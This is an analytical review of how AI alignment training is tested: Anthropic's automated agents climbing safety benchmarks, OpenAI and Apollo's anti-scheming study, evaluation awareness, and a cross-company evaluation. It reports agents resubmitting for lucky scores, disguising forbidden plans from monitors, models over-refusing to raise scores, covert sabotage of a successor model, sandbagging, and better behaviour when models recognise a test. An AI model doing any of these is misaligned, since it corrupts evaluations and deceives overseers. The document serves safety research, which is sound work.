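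A larger version of the experiment used jailbreaks. Each of three eight-agent teams optimized for a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three scores it had not been optimized for. On average, these scores changed by no more than 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale; one rose and two fell.

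One of the three scores measures whether the model still answers harmless questions, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness. A model that refuses more would score higher on the two jailbreak benchmarks and lower on this one. But two of the three scores fell, so at least one jailbreak score fell, which extra refusals cannot explain.

Making the model refuse more requests was still the easiest way to raise its score. On StrongREJECT, methods that the team rejected for making the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods it accepted. The most extreme rejected method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests.

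These experiments support using several benchmarks, but the evidence on transfer comes from only four winning methods on two failures. Using several benchmarks also helps less when they resemble each other. The three deception benchmarks are all parts of MASK, so they share its authors and its definition of a lie.

### Which result is the test

The agents never saw the hidden benchmark or its scores, and their top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also compared the leading methods on the hidden benchmark and chose the best one to try on larger models and in a different kind of test. They call the benchmark a validation set for this purpose, because the chosen method may have won partly by luck.

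The team treats Petri as the test because it did not use Petri to choose between methods. In a Petri audit, one AI model, the auditor, reads a short description of a failure, invents a scenario meant to provoke that failure, and talks to the model under study. A second AI model, the judge, rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The team ran audits with one, three and five turns. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and number of turns.

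Scores on the benchmarks the agents optimized for are the most inflated, because each is the highest of about 150 noisy results. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top scorer would on average look about 2.6 standard errors better than it is. The agents' methods differed in quality, so the real inflation is smaller. It matters more for sycophancy, at 26%, than for deception, at 82%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare the agents with people. They asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, for example, it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. But the researchers could not see their ideas' scores and use them to make improvements, so Chen and colleagues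 do not treat this as a direct comparison.

A chart in Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it is. It shows the agents closing 85% of the deception gap and the humans closing 20%, but the agents' figure is the average of their best results across several runs, while the humans' figure is the average of six ideas, each submitted once. According to the same summary, Claude's best method on deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

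### What happened outside the benchmarks

The team also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement on the hidden benchmark persisted. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different developer, so these methods do not depend on quirks of one company's models. But the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

The Petri results were more uneven. For two failures, the team published scores from 100 three-turn audits per method.

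| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The ranking includes only methods that had improved scores on every benchmark they were optimized on. Even so, the method ranked lowest on deception made the model significantly more deceptive in the audit.

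The winning methods closed 86% of the gap to a perfect Petri score of 1 for prompt injection, but only 28% for deception. On the climbed benchmarks, the figures were similar, at 79% and 82%. The weaker deception result on Petri may be because the deception benchmarks all came from one source, or because Petri's scenarios were harder for deception. Petri also scores the worst moment in a conversation, so one lapse can lead to a bad score for an otherwise honest exchange. Comparing only two failures isn't enough to separate these explanations.

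Under audit, the winning method for deception did no better than the one near the middle, and for prompt injection the difference was small. The second half of the climb raised benchmark scores much more than it improved audited behaviour. This would be expected if the agents were increasingly fitting their methods to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest other possible explanations, for example that models this small had nearly reached the safest behaviour they could learn. They also note that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether progress really stopped.

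Another experiment showed more directly that a better benchmark score can come with worse behaviour elsewhere. The team repeated the search on sycophancy but let the agents train only methods that a judge model considered novel. The best novel method closed 34% of the gap, against 23% for the best ordinary method, but it did worse than the ordinary method under Petri and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the same restriction left the benchmark score unchanged and greatly improved the Petri score.

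### Safeguards against cheating

After the tricks in the April study, the August team made cheating harder. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate program tested it and returned only overall scores, so the agents could no longer discover a label by changing one answer at a time. The hidden benchmark's data was stored under a user account whose files the agents had no permission to read.

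Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, the reasons for it and the data. The system then locked the text so that the agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the result. This form of preregistration does not reduce the inflation from reporting the best of 150 methods, because the agents wrote a paper for every method.

A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or answers from larger models. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code. Chen and colleagues write that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" because it never sees the test examples. That claim is too strong, because the agents saw their score on each benchmark after every attempt, and that feedback can leak information, as it did for contestants in Aletheia's Quest. The agents that optimized for a single benchmark never saw its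 test examples either, but their methods worked for little beyond that benchmark.

After each run, AI monitors searched the agents' full records, including their reasoning, for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The team reported none of the 39 as a winner.

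Even with the repeated submissions removed, luck can still inflate scores, because an agent can make a trivial change to its method and resubmit it without breaking any rule. With about 150 attempts per failure, these permitted resubmissions probably inflated the winning scores more than the 39 violations did.

The count also covers only cheating that one Claude model recognised in the records of another. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

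### How independent the tests were

Outside groups built most of the benchmarks and had no stake in whether AI agents could raise their scores on them. The benchmarks also existed before the agents devised their methods, so nobody could have designed a benchmark to suit a particular method. This makes the study less vulnerable to biased benchmark design than most self-built tests in alignment research.

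The researchers still decided which benchmarks to include. They read about 25 examples and 25 model replies from each candidate and checked that the labels were right, that the benchmark provoked the intended behaviour and that it differed from the others in the suite. The criteria are sensible, but applying them takes judgement, and the researchers had an interest in the agents succeeding. They also had to adapt some of the material. One test of racial bias, for instance, is based on a 2004 field experiment with job applications, which somebody must have turned into a test for language models. Some of the outsiders were also connected with Anthropic. Samuel Marks, for example, co-wrote both AuditBench and the paper behind the rubric-tampering test.

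They chose models with room for improvement. A model qualified only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for a failure, and they took the qualifying model with the most room. This makes sense for a study of how to fix failures, since a model without the failure has nothing to fix. But the results describe only five small models across the ten failures, and those models did badly to begin with. A low starting score may also be partly bad luck, in which case it would tend to rise on retesting even without training. With around 200 questions per benchmark, this effect is probably small compared with most of the gains.

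Some hidden benchmarks differ more than others from the ones the agents optimized against. For power seeking, the agents optimized against some MACHIAVELLI games and the researchers tested on others. For privacy, the researchers hid the part of PrivaCI-Bench on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and let the agents optimize against other parts. In both cases, the hidden data share their builders, format and scoring with some of the data the agents used, so any quirks in these would carry over. The other eight hidden benchmarks come from a different source than the ones the agents used.

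Chen and colleagues also required every hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the climbed ones. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and tested only the first. This is fair to the methods, but it means a success on "deception" covers only one kind of lie. Lie detectors did much worse when outside researchers changed the kind of lie.

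Petri was a stronger test in one way, because its auditor invents new scenarios instead of drawing on a benchmark. But it was not fully independent, since Anthropic researchers were among its authors, although another organisation, Meridian Labs, now hosts the code. The August team wrote the descriptions of each failure and the scoring rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and another Claude model had devised the methods. If Claude models tend to rate the same kinds of reply as safe, the judge may favour methods that train for those replies, even where people would disagree. The ban on training with Claude's answers reduces this risk, because the small models were trained mostly on their own replies, fixed templates and public data. Repeating the audits with another company's model as judge would be a simple check.

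### When the audit becomes the target

In three further trials, the agents optimised directly for the Petri score. In two of these, 12 agents spent a week on each of two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one.

The team rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested. The check on refusals determined the result. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the winner had an overall score of 21.6, and every higher-scoring method, up to the best at 48.0, had made the model refuse too much. The winner on the larger model passed by 0.001 points on the judge's ten-point scale, so a slightly different set of conversations could have disqualified it.

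In the third trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Anthropic says these scores nearly match and that the solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri to choose among its solutions, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the winning score is biased upward in the same way as the agents' benchmark scores. The comparison with the released model is also uneven, because production training has to cover much more than the ten failures this audit measured. Chen and colleagues caution that the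 result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

The trial shows that an agent can quickly improve a strong model's score on a chosen audit. Finding out how much of the improvement is real would require testing the trained model on something that played no part in the search. The public benchmarks from the main experiments would be a start, unless Opus 4.8 already scores too high on them to leave room for improvement.

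## OpenAI's anti-scheming training, tested by Apollo Research

Anthropic did both the training and the audit in the trial on Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI had earlier brought in an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, to test a method for reducing scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research released their joint study in September 2025 and summarised it separately in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

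The researchers did not think models of the time pursued coherent secret goals over long periods, so they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

### Learning to reason from a specification

The method is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique that teaches a model to reason from written rules before it acts. The rules in this study prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, even for a good cause. A model that cannot comply should refuse the task and tell someone. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk by Apollo's chief executive, describes the training:

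1. The model attempts a set of tasks with the rules in its prompt.
2. The researchers keep only the attempts in which it behaves well and refers to the rules in its reasoning.
3. They fine-tune the model on these attempts with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them unaided.
4. They apply reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding the model only for what it does.

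The reward in the last training step does not depend on the model's reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behavior. Hobbhahn acknowledges that the fine-tuning step already puts some of this pressure on the reasoning.

The training covered only one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule. Each task came with a rule that the model had to break to finish it, so the right response was to refuse. A model could have earned full marks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

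### Results on other kinds of covert action

The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. These covered sabotage, sandbagging, reward hacking and other failures, in settings from software engineering to games. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) revisits some of these evaluations. It describes one in which a model privately answers a survey that will decide its powers in a later deployment. The model must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The evaluation tests whether the model changes its answers for the board.

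| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in ordinary chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows show a roughly 30-fold reduction in behaviours the training did not include. This is a stricter test than new examples of secret rule-breaking would have been. Hobbhahn says the training generalised somewhat better than he had expected.

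The figures are conservative because the roughly six people who spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged case counted only those in which the model clearly intended to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates. This would not change the 30-fold reduction unless training also made the models less explicit about their intentions, which it might have done, since the fine-tuning examples all contained reasoning that referred to the rules. Publishing the looser count for each model, before and after training, would help show whether the reduction holds.

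The last row comes from Chat Deception, an internal OpenAI evaluation made of conversations that resemble real use. In one type of case, ChatGPT claims to have fixed a user's code when it has not. Deception fell by only about half. OpenAI warns that this evaluation uses a different measurement method from the others and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. Even so, the weakest result came from the developer's own test, which was also the closest to ordinary use.

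Some of the remaining failures were serious. The trained models sometimes took covert actions without mentioning the rules, or cited the rules and broke them anyway. Very rarely, they invented a rule. Hobbhahn describes cases in which a model reasoned that the first principle required it to lie, and then lied.

### Hidden goals and further training

The researchers also tried the method on a model organism. They trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, which they presented as its successor, although o4-mini never had access to the real GPT-5. o4-mini took computing resources from GPT-5, or set such demanding safety requirements that nobody could deploy GPT-5. It also became much more likely to take covert actions unrelated to GPT-5.

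Anti-scheming training largely suppressed this. The model sabotaged GPT-5 less often, and when it did, it tended to do so openly. In one case it announced its plan, carried it out and then emailed people about it. But the researchers still found covert sabotage when they searched harder for failures.

This experiment partly answers an objection from a reader of the study's Alignment Forum announcement, *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*. The reader worried that the training might carry over from one scenario that pressures a model into deception to another, but not to a model that is actually misaligned. The saboteur did have a bad goal of its own, but the researchers had not trained it to resist further training, and a real schemer might resist by pretending to have changed.

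Developers often train a model further after its safety training, which can weaken the effect. After the anti-scheming training, the researchers trained o4-mini further on coding, using more than 100 times as much computing power. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The share of cases in which it cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it argued more often that finishing the task mattered more than avoiding covert action.

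### Recognising the test

A model would do well on all 26 evaluations whether it had learned to be honest or had learned to recognise honesty tests and behave well only in them. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

The researchers counted how often a model's reasoning clearly stated that it was in a test of its alignment or honesty. They did not count vaguer remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation. After anti-scheming training, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The rate also rose from 2.0% to 20.6% in a separate OpenAI training run that included no safety training, so anti-scheming training is not the only cause of such increases.

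The researchers edited o3's reasoning to test whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Comparing cases in which the model mentions a test with cases in which it doesn't can't show this, because those cases may differ in other ways. The researchers removed mentions of a test from the reasoning and had the model continue, repeating this until no sign of awareness remained. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. (The transcript of Hobbhahn's talk gives this as a rise in awareness, but he must mean covert actions.) They also inserted remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" into reasoning that had contained none, and covert actions fell from 24% to 18%.

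Awareness of being tested reduces covert actions, but stated awareness cannot explain most of o3's improvement. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of these without that awareness, its covert action rate would have been at most 4.9%, compared with 13.0% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives at most 5.8%, compared with 8.7%.

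The strict count can miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing it down, or reasons about it in other terms. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a broader category, metagaming, which covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that exists outside the scenario's story. The released version of o3, which had not had the anti-scheming training, metagamed in 58.3% of samples on an impossible coding task. If metagaming affects behaviour similarly, awareness could explain much more of the improvement than the strict count suggests.

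Models may also stop writing out this reasoning. On a test of whether a model falsifies logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had adopted better motives or had merely stopped writing about oversight. More metagaming does not always accompany better behaviour, either. On a sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

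### Why an outside test has the same problem

An outside test builder guards against bias in the people who design the test, but not against evaluation awareness, which is a property of the model. In the score model, the interaction averages out over many independent benchmarks. But if a model can recognise every benchmark as a test, all its scores shift in the same direction, and averaging them gives a precise estimate of how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

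Having an outside group build a test may not make it harder for the model to recognise. On five of the anti-scheming evaluations, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that OpenAI's model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is another AI safety organisation, and the model seemed to use its name for almost anything connected with evaluation or safety. It had apparently learned what safety tests look like, whoever builds them.

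The effect also appears with other models and behaviours. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation made almost all the models mention testing more often and greatly reduced the bias.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has merely overfitted to the features of tests from one that uses those features to pursue different aims in different contexts. Only the second is scheming, but the paper argues that the two look identical within the evaluation, so a test alone cannot show why a model behaves better in it.

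Some models' awareness of being tested has made their results almost impossible to interpret. Hobbhahn reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this awareness in 54% of cases on Apollo's strictest measure, and says he can no longer trust the numbers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

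More realistic tests would help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers collected records of models in real deployments and measured whether a model could distinguish them from test scenarios. This can show whether the task or the simulated environment reveals that a scenario is a test. But developers hold most records of real use, so outside evaluators may have to depend on them more to make tests more realistic.

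### How independent Apollo was

Apollo was more deeply involved in the study than an examiner who receives a finished model.

| Part of the study | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI |
| Model training and infrastructure | Mainly OpenAI |
| Training environments | Apollo |
| Evaluations and analysis | Mainly Apollo |
| Chat Deception | OpenAI |

Apollo therefore helped to build the training material and led the testing. OpenAI says that different researchers built the test environments independently, using different methods. This makes it less likely that the models succeeded by recognising details from training. But the training and tests used the same definition of a covert action, and the two teams shared the training and test data, so the evaluations were not blind. In the score model, the shared definition could raise the interaction even though the individual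 scenarios were new. Chat Deception used a different measurement method and showed a smaller effect, which fits this explanation and several others.

Apollo also depended on OpenAI for access. It needed to read the models' private reasoning to confirm each covert action, and OpenAI let it read a limited amount during the project, which lasted about six months. The two have since renewed their partnership. An evaluator in this position has some reason to avoid offending the developer, and as a co-author it shares the credit for a good result.

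OpenAI invented the method, so Apollo had less reason to want it to succeed. As an organisation that studies scheming, Apollo also benefits if the problem remains important. It concluded in the published study that the method is "not sufficient for future models". In the Alignment Forum discussion, one of the study's authors was "very unenthusiastic" about trying to improve the approach. The author described covert actions as a very easy part of the problem, and expected misbehaviour scores on such tests to fall to zero over time whether or not anyone solves the rest.

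These statements make it unlikely that Apollo softened its conclusions to please OpenAI, but they do not show what would have happened if Apollo had chosen the tests without helping to design the training.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a different arrangement, with each running its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An agent based on Claude held more than a thousand long conversations with the models in invented situations, and a Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

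Bowman and colleagues found o3 as well aligned as Anthropic's best models, or better, on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. All six models were sometimes sycophantic, though the researchers considered this a problem for every model except o3. In the report's summary, they also rate o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as the Claude models, but in the detailed findings it did worse than them in several areas, including misuse.

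OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy. On 13 scheming scenarios that OpenAI designed with Apollo, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse.

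The findings are most credible where a company's own tests favoured its competitor, as when Anthropic praised o3. The exchange also resembles the biologists' swap of study designs, since each company's tests were run on both companies' models. But the swap was uneven, and neither company claimed its comparisons were precise.

Anthropic ran most of its conversations through a text-only system built for Claude, in which GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also could not preserve the OpenAI models' private reasoning between turns. It therefore attributed most of Claude's greater success at hidden sabotage to the set-up. The set-up made OpenAI's models look safer because they were less able to carry out the sabotage, although outsiders' lack of skill with a method can also make the method look bad.

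The tests also reflected faults each company already knew about. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, and OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by searching for ones in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved. That search should have made OpenAI's models look worse than Anthropic's, but OpenAI found almost no difference between them. Models from both companies may share the same weaknesses, or the Claude models might have done worse on a neutral set of scenarios.

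The exchange could not show whether any training method works, because it compared finished models that differed in many ways. Its testers were more independent of the developer than Apollo had been, but they had less access to the models. Apollo, as OpenAI's partner, had been able to read the models' private reasoning, while Anthropic could not use tests that depend on it.

### The search for an outside retest

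No group outside OpenAI and Apollo appears to have published a retest of the anti-scheming versions of o3 and o4-mini. Outsiders would need access to both the trained models and their private reasoning to repeat the original count.

The closest work is *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. They used deliberative alignment as a baseline for their own method, which trains a model on documents about its specification before the usual alignment training. They used different models and a different specification from OpenAI's, and had an interest in their own method doing better, so the comparison is weak evidence about OpenAI's results.

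Later tests of midtraining were less favourable. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) confirmed some of the benefits but found that midtraining did not make up for situations missing from the later training. The benefits also shrank considerably when that training used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a related version and found no improvement over the baseline on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

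Another result from Anthropic in 2026 shows why a retest of the anti-scheming models should include tests unlike their training. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its evaluations. The model's score on that evaluation improved, but automated audits not used in the training found no less misalignment than before. OpenAI and Apollo guarded against this by training on one kind of covert action and testing on many others. An outside group could go further by writing scenarios based on its own definition of scheming and checking whether the models can tell those scenarios from ordinary use.
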